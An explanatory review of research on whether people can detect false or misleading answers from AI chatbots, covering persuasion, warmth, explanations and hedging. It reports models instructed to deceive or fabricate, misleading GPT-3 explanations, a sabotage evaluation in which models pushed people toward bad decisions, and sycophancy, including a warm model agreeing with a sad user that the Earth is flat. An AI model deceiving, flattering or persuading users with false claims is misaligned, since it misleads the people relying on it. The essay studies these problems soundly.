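Political opinions are a less clear case than conspiracy theories or quiz answers, because a model can argue for one without saying anything false. Its false statements are mostly errors or fabrications, since usually nobody has told it to lie. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with models that tried to change their minds. Models can also mislead with a single piece of text, such as an explanation attached to a news headline, but in this study conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

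The most persuasive models made the most factual claims. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. It also made some models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate.

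These results could mean that false claims are especially persuasive, or that a model that makes many claims has to include doubtful ones. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, too little for a strong test, and the model became no more persuasive. But the number of inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, so the second explanation looks more likely. Listeners responded to the amount of apparent evidence, and its accuracy made little difference.

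A further set of experiments included a question much closer to lie detection, asking listeners after their conversations how far their partner had "lied or made things up". These experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations, without telling the listeners which they were talking to. The models shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters and by 5.9 more than professional canvassers. In a separate experiment, people gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to a model than after a chat on a neutral topic, but only about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

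Those ratings had a correlation of 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. For comparison, the hit rates in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis imply a correlation of about 0.09 between people's verdicts and whether a speaker was lying. Listeners who heard more inaccurate claims felt they had learned just as much as those who heard fewer.

This is the most direct evidence available that people in conversation don't notice false claims, but it doesn't quite measure whether they detect lies. Nobody told these models to lie, so a listener who thought a mistaken model was sincere would be right to give it a low rating for lying. But the phrase "made things up" also covers fabrication, so one would expect at least some correlation between the ratings and the false claims. Errors in the automatic fact-checking would weaken any correlation, and so would most conversations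 having a similar share of false claims. The true correlation is probably somewhat stronger than 0.05, but it would have to be many times stronger for listeners to be any good at noticing false claims.

The amount of material may be part of the reason. Models wrote an average of 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which leaves about 23 seconds per claim, including time spent reading and typing. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, the number of claims fell to about 12 and the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The researchers didn't report whether listeners spotted false claims any better in the slower conversations.

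Liu and colleagues linked part of Claude's advantage to its use of extreme words such as "completely". In the experiments with debaters, however, the models used fewer such words than people did, and adjusting for this didn't reduce their advantage. Five to ten months after the conversations, the average shift from talking to a model had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

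### Knowing that a model may be misleading

People are better at spotting lies when they have a specific reason for suspicion. In Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024), models that pushed people harder towards a bad business decision swayed them more, but also made them more suspicious.

Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *RogueAI*, made suspicion the whole point of the exercise. Players questioned two models in Italian, knowing that exactly one of them had permission to deceive within a fictional scenario, and then said which it was. They were right in 56.6% of 415 completed games. For a choice between two, this gives

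$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,z(0.566) \approx 0.24$$

which is the same as Bond and DePaulo's average for people judging each other.

The players could have done better, because the conversations contained clues. The deceptive model tended to be less helpful, write less and hedge differently from its honest partner, and a simple rule based on these differences identified it 75.6% of the time. That figure may overstate the rule's accuracy if the researchers devised the rule from the same games. The clues also seem specific to this game. In the conspiracy experiments, people found the misleading model more informative, so someone who had learned from *RogueAI* to distrust the less forthcoming model would have been wrong there.

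A warning about the model's purpose may be more useful than a clue about its style. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested two notices on about 1,500 people who discussed policy issues with a chatbot. It reports that disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. The other notice identified the chatbot as an AI, which could add very little because 98% of the people who saw no label already knew it. The notice about intent gave people information they couldn't easily have learned from the text, although about a fifth of those who saw it didn't recall it correctly afterwards.

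## Fluency, friendliness and detailed explanations

Most people who use a chatbot never see a notice about its purpose, so they have to judge its answers by how they read. Chatbot answers tend to read smoothly, sound friendly and give plenty of reasons, all of which might make them more believable. Readers are right to be swayed by these qualities only if these qualities are more common in true answers than in false ones.

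### Fluency

Processing fluency is how easily people take something in. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the truth effect, and clear print can also make a statement seem truer. The usual explanation is that things that are easy to take in feel familiar, and people treat familiarity as a sign of truth. This is often reasonable, because people repeat a true statement more often than any one of the false statements they could make instead. Good writing can also be a fair sign of truth, since someone who explains Austrian inheritance law in three clear paragraphs has probably studied it.

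A language model can write those three paragraphs whether or not it has the law right. *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth* (Vidotto, 2026), a self-published essay, argues that models can seem designed to deceive because developers train them to write plausibly and reward them for persuasive answers, while readers are prone to the truth effect. The essay includes no experiment, but its point about plausible writing is hard to dispute.

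If nearly all of a model's answers are fluent, fluency can't help a reader tell which ones are true. But it might not make the reader worse at this. If smooth prose makes every answer slightly more believable, true or false, the reader becomes more trusting and d′ stays the same. Fluency would do more damage if it also hid faults that clumsier writing would expose.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Anderl and colleagues in which people found information more credible in a conversation than in static text like a Wikipedia article, and were worse at noticing its inaccuracies. It also cites a study by Mayerhofer and colleagues (2025) in which people who mainly used chatbots to look things up were more confident even when they did badly. Several of them thought the chatbot was more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded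 reasonable" or "made sense".

Programmers have reacted in a similar way. Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time, but people trust it* (2024) reports that researchers at Purdue University put 517 programming questions to ChatGPT and found misinformation in 52% of the answers. People were still inclined to trust the answers because they were polite and well written. The misinformation consisted of errors rather than lies, since nobody had told ChatGPT to mislead anyone. The answers were also much wordier than those written by people, so it is hard to say how much of the trust came from fluency and how much from length or politeness.

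In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 write short explanations of why news headlines were true or false, including some that deliberately argued for the wrong verdict. The honest and misleading explanations didn't differ significantly in reading level, length, emotional tone or subjectivity, so readers could have learned almost nothing from these features about which explanations to believe.

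Ease of reading may have slightly influenced readers. When GPT-3 argued that a true headline was false, people believed the headline less if the explanation was easier to read, by about 0.01 on a five-point scale for every point on a 100-point readability scale. But the result was only borderline significant, the researchers looked for it after the experiment, and readability made no difference when GPT-3 argued that a false headline was true. Fluency probably matters more in a long answer on an unfamiliar subject than in a sentence or two about the news.

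People make a similar mistake about each other when they believe speakers because they seem competent.

### A friendly assistant with false answers

A chatbot's conversational style can affect trust even when what it says is absurd. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment at Penn State with 477 people who thought they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list and received false information in reply, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The assistant was highly conversational with some participants and less so with others. People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

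The researchers arranged for the answers to be false, so they made the decision to mislead, whatever the model would have said on its own. To explain why the style worked, Liao and Sundar conclude in *Chat but Verify* that people are less likely to think of a conversational assistant as a mechanical thing that can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. In an earlier conference abstract, with about the same number of participants, they attributed the effect to a stronger sense of social presence, the feeling of dealing with somebody. The evidence for the effect on trust is therefore stronger than the evidence for either explanation.

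Liao and Sundar also tested whether a chance to check the answer would help. Some participants had no such option, some saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, some had to click a verification button to continue, and some could choose whether to click it. The button showed whether evidence supported the answer. The icon alone didn't reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those who had the choice did so.

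Liao and Sundar assigned each participant a version, but people with the optional button chose whether to click it. Those who clicked may have already doubted the answer, and that doubt, rather than the check, may explain some of the drop in their trust. Comparing the people who had to click with those who had no button is fairer, because neither group had a choice. The groups were also small. If the researchers divided participants equally, about 119 had the optional button and fewer than 60 used it.

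The assistant's answers were all false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. An icon that made people suspicious of everything would have done as well in this experiment as one that helped them tell good answers from bad. The written warning about GPT-3.5's answers did make readers somewhat better at telling good answers from bad. The icon might have done the same for a health assistant that was sometimes right, but the icon experiment couldn't have detected that.

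People may also still follow advice that they rate as less credible. In *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish between skepticism (recognizing that an answer is wrong or may need checking), verification, and reliance (using the answer to make a decision). They note that researchers often confuse the three.

### The same answer in a warmer tone

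Yazan and colleagues measured how much people relied on a GPT-4.1 chatbot that was right half the time. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with the chatbot's answer. One question asked which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito.

The researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict and collected answers from the model until they had a right one and a wrong one for each. The wrong answers were therefore errors, or at least the model hadn't been asked to give them. To make a warm version of each neutral answer, they had the model rewrite it with emojis and emotional language, then added "Amazing question!" at the start and an offer to keep chatting at the end. The facts stayed the same, so any difference in how people responded came from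 the style.

People were more likely to go along with the warm chatbot when it was wrong. Yazan and colleagues think this is because people were less certain on those questions. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, a modest difference. An ordinary chatbot already seems fairly warm, so a comparison with a cold one might have shown a bigger effect.

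Participants could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Some people checked every answer and others never did, depending mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, such as how much they trusted them, rather than on the particular answer. This supports the worry about the Penn State button, because people who click it may already differ from those who don't before they read the answer. It also suggests that few people check an answer because something in it looks wrong.

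Other research on friendliness has given mixed results. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and reached the conclusion in their title, contrary to what the other two experiments would suggest. Politeness differs somewhat from warmth, though, since an assistant can be courteous without being enthusiastic. Yazan and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which warmth didn't make people more willing to accept a chatbot but did make it seem less risky. In a 2025 study they cite, people put more trust in an extroverted AI financial adviser even though its guidance was worse. Warmth probably increases trust often, but not always.

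### Whether warm models are less accurate

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that models trained to sound friendlier were less often correct, so a friendly tone is not a good reason to trust an answer. They took more than 1,600 real conversations between people and chatbots and had the chatbots' replies rewritten to be warmer while trying to keep the content the same. They then trained five existing models further on the warmer replies. The smallest was a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and the most capable was GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the new models sounded warmer.

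The researchers compared each warm model with its original on tests of general knowledge, common misconceptions, disinformation and medicine. The originals got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the model and the test. Warm training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, ranging from 4.9 in general knowledge to 8.6 in medicine. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, presumably for the worse cases.

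The gap was wider when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both kinds of model made more mistakes on such questions, but the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. This is sycophancy, the tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear. The gap also widened, to 11.9 points, when the user expressed sadness but no false belief. When a user said they were feeling down and thought the Earth was flat, one warm model apologized for their troubles and agreed that it was flat.

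These errors may include some lies. Four of the five warm models did about as well as their originals on a standard test of broad knowledge, so the training hadn't erased much of their knowledge. If a model answers a question correctly when it is asked neutrally, but wrongly when a sad user who believes the earth is flat asks it, the model is lying by Ren and colleagues' test. But Ibrahim and colleagues compared error rates and didn't check whether a model had contradicted itself on individual questions.

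The researchers suggest that the models learned warmth from human writing, in which people who are being kind often avoid contradicting each other. To check whether any further training would have done the same damage, they trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, brief and unemotional. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with changes ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), also reports on two models that were told to be warm but not trained to be, which companies that deploy a chatbot can do with a one-sentence instruction. Their accuracy fell too, but by a smaller amount and less consistently.

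Warmth is therefore a sign of error, though a rough calculation suggests it is a weak one. Suppose a reader sees equal numbers of answers from a warm model and its original, and the original is wrong 20% of the time. The warm model would then be wrong about 27.4% of the time. A reader who called every answer from the warm model false and every other answer true would have a d′ of about 0.26, close to the average for people judging human lies. The correlation between warmth and falsehood would be about .09, as weak as the average cue to human lying.

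Most people seem to trust warmer chatbots more. Unlike judges of human lies, they might be reading a cue backwards. However, the experiments that suggest this measured different things with different chatbots, and nobody in them had to choose between a warm model and its less warm original. Knowing that warmth goes with error would also be little help to someone who uses a single chatbot, because the chatbot would sound about equally warm when right and when wrong. It would be more useful to someone choosing between chatbots.

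The content of a warm answer may help readers judge it more than its tone does. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 announcement of the research, most models reject the myth that coughing prevents heart attacks, but a warmer model began its reply, "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack". A reader might notice that this doesn't answer the question, but only if they were looking for an answer rather than sympathy.

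### Explanations for right and wrong verdicts

Explanations should help people judge an answer, because a bad explanation has flaws they can notice. Danry and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 1,192 Americans. About half judged news headlines and the rest judged trivia, such as whether the black box in a plane is black. Each person rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict, and could then change the rating. The verdict was wrong about half the time. Some people saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw GPT-3's reasons.

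The researchers generated the reasons by having GPT-3 complete the words "This is TRUE because..." or "This is FALSE because...", depending on the verdict. The misleading explanations were therefore falsehoods that GPT-3 was prompted to write. Nobody tested whether GPT-3 had the right answer, so some may have been honest mistakes that happened to fit the prompt.

This table gives people's average ratings after they saw the verdict, worked out from the coefficients in the paper.

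| AI system's verdict | False headlines | True headlines | False trivia | True trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no explanation | 1.68 | 3.62 | 2.29 | 3.81 |
| Right, with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 | 2.27 | 3.90 |
| Wrong, no explanation | 2.39 | 2.61 | 3.48 | 2.43 |
| Wrong, with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 | 3.47 | 2.25 |

Most of the effect came from the verdict. People who saw a wrong verdict without any reasons rated false headlines 0.71 points higher than people who saw a right one, and true headlines about a point lower. Adding a misleading explanation raised ratings of false headlines and lowered ratings of true ones by another quarter of a point each, so people rated false headlines as slightly more believable than true ones.

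Explanations also helped a little when the verdict was right, widening the gap between true and false headlines by 0.22 points, but misleading explanations narrowed it by 0.50. If these figures are accurate, explanations would help people on balance only when the AI system is right more than about 70% of the time. The dermatology experiment implied a similar figure for lay people. Both estimates are rough, but readers who could tell good explanations from bad ones would benefit even from a system that was right much less often.

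For trivia, explanations made no significant difference. People followed the AI's verdict, and a wrong verdict led them to rate false statements about a point higher than true ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that people have less at stake in trivia and don't need reasons. Participants may also have had less information to judge by. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes the version of the study presented at a conference the following year. It covers only the nearly 600 people who judged headlines and omits the trivia result.

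### Why the misleading explanations moved people more

The 2024 paper's title says that deceptive systems with explanations are more convincing than honest ones. This is based on people changing their ratings more after misleading explanations than after honest ones (0.68 points versus 0.39 for headlines, and 0.94 versus 0.54 for trivia). The text presents these two differences as results for true and false headlines, but the coefficient table lists one under headlines and the other under trivia. The researchers hadn't planned the comparison between misleading and honest explanations in advance, and whether an explanation was misleading accounted for only 2–4% of the variation in how much people changed their ratings.

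People who are already right also have less room to improve than to get worse. Somebody who rates a true headline 3.5 can go up by at most 1.5 points after an honest explanation, but can go down by 2.5 after a misleading one. If both explanations move the person by the same fraction of the available distance, the misleading one will have an effect about 1.7 times as large, which is close to the observed ratio. Because 3.5 is an invented starting point, the example doesn't prove that this accounts for the whole difference, but it shows that misleading explanations needn't be better arguments to have a larger effect.

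The comparison between a verdict with reasons and the same verdict without them is stronger evidence, because participants were randomly assigned to see the reasons or not. It shows that people respond to an explanation even when it supports the wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues cite later work with ChatGPT that found similar results. In a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, people who checked claims using ChatGPT's explanations worked faster than people who read Wikipedia passages and were about as accurate overall, but they did worse when the explanation was wrong. The conspiracy conversations with much newer models were also persuasive when most of the supporting claims were false.

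### Knowledge and logic as defenses

People who said they knew more about a headline were not better protected against misleading explanations. When the verdict was right and came without reasons, people one standard deviation higher in self-rated knowledge rated false headlines 0.11 points lower. When a misleading explanation accompanied the headline, they rated it only about 0.05 points lower, which is practically no difference. Their usual advantage disappeared, but they didn't believe the false headlines more than other people did. They also still rated true headlines somewhat higher, even after an explanation of why those headlines were false. These results don't quite support the suggestion by Danry and colleagues, repeated in MIT Media Lab's summary, that people who say they know more may be more susceptible.

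Self-rated knowledge is also a poor measure of actual knowledge, and actual knowledge did protect the physicians in the dermatology experiment. Scores on a test of how readily people question their first answer to a puzzle didn't predict resistance to the misleading explanations either.

Bad logic did make the explanations less persuasive. Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if the verdict must be right when the explanation is true. For example, GPT-3 argued that the Empire State Building doesn't have more than 70 elevators because it has only 44. This is valid, and a reader would have to know the real number to object. To defend a false headline about the Biden administration begging Donald Trump for nuclear command codes, GPT-3 cited a Trump campaign remark that Biden was running from his record. The remark has nothing to do with the codes, which a reader could see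 without special knowledge.

The paper says that illogical explanations "significantly increase" belief in false headlines, but this must be a mistake, because the coefficient is −0.35 and the next sentence says that people were more likely to reject such explanations. With the other coefficients included, people rated false headlines about 2.35 after an illogical misleading explanation and 2.58 after a logical one. The difference is real but small, and it didn't appear for true headlines or trivia.

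Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot bad reasoning. That would probably help with explanations as poor as the one about the nuclear codes. But GPT-3 also gave bad reasons for correct verdicts. It rightly said that Anthony Fauci hadn't won the Nobel Peace Prize, but its reason was that Barack Obama won it in 2009. The researchers had chosen the explanations so that roughly equal shares of the honest and misleading ones were logical, which meant readers couldn't use logic to tell which verdicts were right. Outside the experiment, a reader who checks only the logic will miss any falsehood that a model supports with a valid argument, because the error is in the premises. Newer models seldom reason as badly as GPT-3 did, so such a reader may catch even less.

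### Length, detail and real references

With human speakers, detail has some value as a sign of honesty. For models, the evidence depends on what one counts. In the warmth experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues found that longer answers were slightly more accurate, but length was a very weak cue, with errors falling by only about 0.3 percentage points for every extra 100 characters. Most of their questions had a single right answer, so longer answers added explanation but few further chances to be marked wrong.

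Open questions are different because each added detail can be false. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes Halluhard, a 2026 test with 950 starting questions about law, research, medicine and programming, each followed by two more. Models that reasoned more fabricated less, up to a point, but they also wrote longer, more detailed answers with more claims that could be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it, which was the best result of any configuration tested. Halluhard measures fabrication, not lying, since the models had no instruction or incentive to mislead.

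Readers can easily take references, like other details, as a sign of care. On research questions, web search cut the share of cases in which Claude Opus 4.5 cited a source that didn't exist from 38.6% to 7%. The share in which the source didn't support what Claude said about it fell proportionally less, from 83.9% to 29.5%. If both rates count the same claims, at least three-quarters of the remaining unsupported claims cited a real source. Confirming that a cited paper exists, by recognizing its title or clicking the link, therefore isn't good reason to trust what the model says is in it.

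## Hedging and expressed confidence

Long explanations and real references are weak signs that an answer is right, but a model can also state how sure it is. Asked for the capital of Mauritania, a model might write "It's Nouakchott", "It's certainly Nouakchott" or "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott". Phrases like "I'm not sure" are hedges. If models hedged mainly when they were wrong, hedges would be a valid cue, and readers could use it without training because they already know what "I'm not sure" means.

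Almost all the research on this cue concerns honest errors, not lies.

### How a model comes to write "I'm not sure"

A language model writes by giving each possible next fragment of text a probability, then choosing one of the likelier ones. After "The capital of Mauritania is", a model might give Nouakchott 60% and share the rest among other cities, but the reader sees only the chosen city. If the model then writes "I'm certain of it", it does so because those words are a likely continuation of the text, and the 60% may not affect them. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn how people express confidence, but not how often people are right when they do.

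Models do have some information about their own accuracy, though. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recorded the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 gave to each option in multiple-choice questions. For trivia questions, they asked a small version of GPT-4o whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". A randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 75% to 78% of the time.

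Little of a model's internal information about whether its answer is right reaches its wording. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one pattern of activity inside models that tracks whether an answer is right, and another that tracks the confidence the model states. The two patterns are almost unrelated (their similarity is below 0.04, where 1 means identical). Adjusting the second pattern to match the first made the stated confidence considerably more accurate.

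The split has several possible causes. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it. Another possible cause is training on human approval. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that models used more hedges than expressions of certainty before this training, and that the pattern reversed afterwards. They also tested a reward model, a program that predicts people's ratings for use in training. On average, it scored plain openings such as "It's" at 4.03, confident openings at 0.82 and hedged openings at −1.86.

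Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a bias among the people who rated the texts. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.5% of those they preferred. But hedged answers are wrong more often, so some raters may have rejected texts for their errors rather than their hedges.

### Calibration and its measures

Calibration is the match between expressed confidence and how often the speaker is right. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups:

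$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of groups, $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are the group's accuracy and average confidence. For example, a hypothetical model answers 100 questions.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
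|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 70% | | 12.5 |

The ECE is 12.5 percentage points, or 0.125. The model's average confidence is 78.5% and its accuracy is 70%, so it is overconfident by 8.5 points overall. The ECE is larger because the model was underconfident in the first group, and ECE counts gaps in either direction as error.

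A low ECE doesn't mean that a reader can tell right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that always states its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero. If the invented model said "70%" after every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, but a reader couldn't use its stated confidence to judge any particular answer.

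Readers need a model's confidence to discriminate between right and wrong answers. A common measure of this is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer comes with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The invented model has an AUC of 62%, while a model that always said "70%" would have an AUC of 50%, no better than guessing. The formula that turned the *RogueAI* players' score into a d′ also works for an AUC, and gives the invented model a d′ of about 0.43.

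A third measure, the Brier score, combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The invented model scores 0.216, and the model that always says "70%" scores 0.210. The second model does slightly better, even though its confidence statements can't separate right answers from wrong ones, because its advantage in calibration is larger than its disadvantage in discrimination.

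### Whether hedges go with errors

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. When the prompt didn't mention confidence, no more than about 5% of answers expressed certainty or doubt. When it asked the models to express their certainty, about 65% of answers did. Across all the prompts that asked for reasoning or certainty, 20% of answers contained expressions of certainty and 14% contained hedges.

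The confident answers were right 53% of the time, while the hedged answers were right 32% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A reader who saw only these two kinds of answer and rejected the hedged ones would reject about 50% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. This gives a d′ of about 0.54, more than twice the average d′ for people judging human lies. Hedges were a useful cue in 2023, but models seldom hedged unless asked.

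More recent studies mostly ask models to state their confidence as a number. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on some easy ones, as people tend to be. Michael and colleagues say the simplest explanation is that difficulty reduces accuracy more than it reduces confidence.

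To vary only the difficulty, the researchers had models guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models also estimated the probability that the guess was within a given number of years of the truth, which the researchers could check against official life tables. For the narrowest range, one year either side, the models' average estimate was 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. Models marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 on these questions, compared with 0.150 for the others. Claude Haiku 3, one of the weaker models, stated an 80% probability when the real one was 53%.

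*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions designed to tempt them into overconfidence. One asked for the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*, and another for the color of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score, 0.103 (lower is better). Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had given 83% confidence every time, it would have scored about 0.143, so its confidence helped separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

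Five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing with a constant stated confidence of 25%. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model released at about the same time as the best ones. The researchers also tested a human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question and scored 0.105, but one person is a very weak benchmark.

A small model's stated confidence can be almost useless as a sign of whether it is right. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), Google's small Gemma 3 4B answered only 15.7% of a set of questions correctly. Its stated confidence and the probabilities it gave to its answers were both poorly calibrated, but stated confidence was much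 worse, with an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.783, compared with 0.497 for the probabilities.

Chatbot users rarely ask for a percentage, so the ordinary phrases models use to express confidence matter more to them. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether each model uses its hedges consistently. If a model consistently said "perhaps" when it was nearly sure, a reader who knew this could still interpret the word. They gave 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions from 11 datasets and told them to hedge when uncertain. To estimate how confident a model was in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted how often the new answers contradicted the sentence. Then they averaged the confidence behind each phrase.

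For new questions of the same kind, these averages were off by 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. For different kinds of question, they were off by 0.12 to 0.29, and GPT-5's average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from including sentences without hedges in the ranking. When these were excluded, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a sentence contains a hedge, but probably little from whether the hedge is "probably" or "perhaps". Even the value of noticing a hedge is uncertain, because the experiment measured whether models contradict themselves, not whether they are right.

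Models may also be worse at signalling doubt in ordinary use than in these tests. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) found that larger models were better calibrated but still overconfident on open-ended questions. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ulmer and colleagues in which models tended to sound helpful and decisive rather than express uncertainty.

### What readers do with hedges

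Zhou and colleagues also tested how people respond to these phrases. They showed 25 people trivia questions about the capitals of obscure countries, along with only the beginning of an imaginary AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's". People then chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. They relied on it about 90% of the time when the opening was confident and about 10% of the time when it was hedged. They also relied on it about 90% of the time when the opening was plain, with no expression of confidence, so they treated plain answers as confident ones. That is a serious problem if most of a model's answers are plain.

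Three more groups of 25 played 50 rounds with complete answers and feedback on each decision. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. In one group, Marvin always sounded confident when it was right and hedged when it was wrong. These players made the right decision 97% of the time, so people can learn to use reliable hedges well.

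In the second group, five of the first 20 answers were confident but wrong, and after that Marvin's wording was always reliable. Players made the right decision 76% of the time in the early rounds and 86% in the later ones, so they hadn't fully recovered. In the third group, Marvin hedged on five right answers early on. Players started at 66% and later reached 98%. It seems easier to forgive an adviser for too much doubt than for too much confidence. However, the groups were small, and the researchers removed the worst-scoring 20% of participants to exclude people who weren't trying, which inflates all the scores.

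Real hedges are much less reliable than Marvin's. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedges that carried no information, because the researchers chose at random which answers to hedge. They had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. Most participants also saw answers that the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

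The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. The d′ figures are calculated from these percentages. For people who didn't see the AI's answers, the table shows how often they reached the same ones on their own.

| | Same answer as AI when it was right | Same answer as AI when it was wrong | Final answers right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
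| AI never hedged | 88.5% | 67.0% | 63.9% | 0.76 |
| First-person hedges | 90.2% | 52.2% | 72.8% | 1.24 |
| Impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 59.9% | 67.9% | 0.96 |
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 74.2% | 1.15 |

First-person hedges made people significantly more accurate, even though the hedges were unrelated to whether the answers were correct. The improvement with impersonal hedges could have been chance. The first-person hedges probably helped by prompting participants to search the internet, which they were allowed to do. In the first-person group, 34% reported searching when the answer had a hedge and 23% when it didn't. Several said they checked because the system expressed uncertainty.

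Within the first-person group, d′ was about 1.3 both for answers with hedges and for answers without them. People were less likely to accept a hedged answer, but no better at judging whether it was right. They also did better on plain answers than the group that never saw a hedge, which suggests that people judge everything a system writes more carefully if it sometimes expresses doubt. People in the two groups that saw hedges were no more likely to accept wrong plain answers than people who saw only plain ones, so there was no sign that they took the absence of a hedge as a guarantee. These comparisons weren't planned, though, and Kim and colleagues had only about 90 to 115 people in each group.

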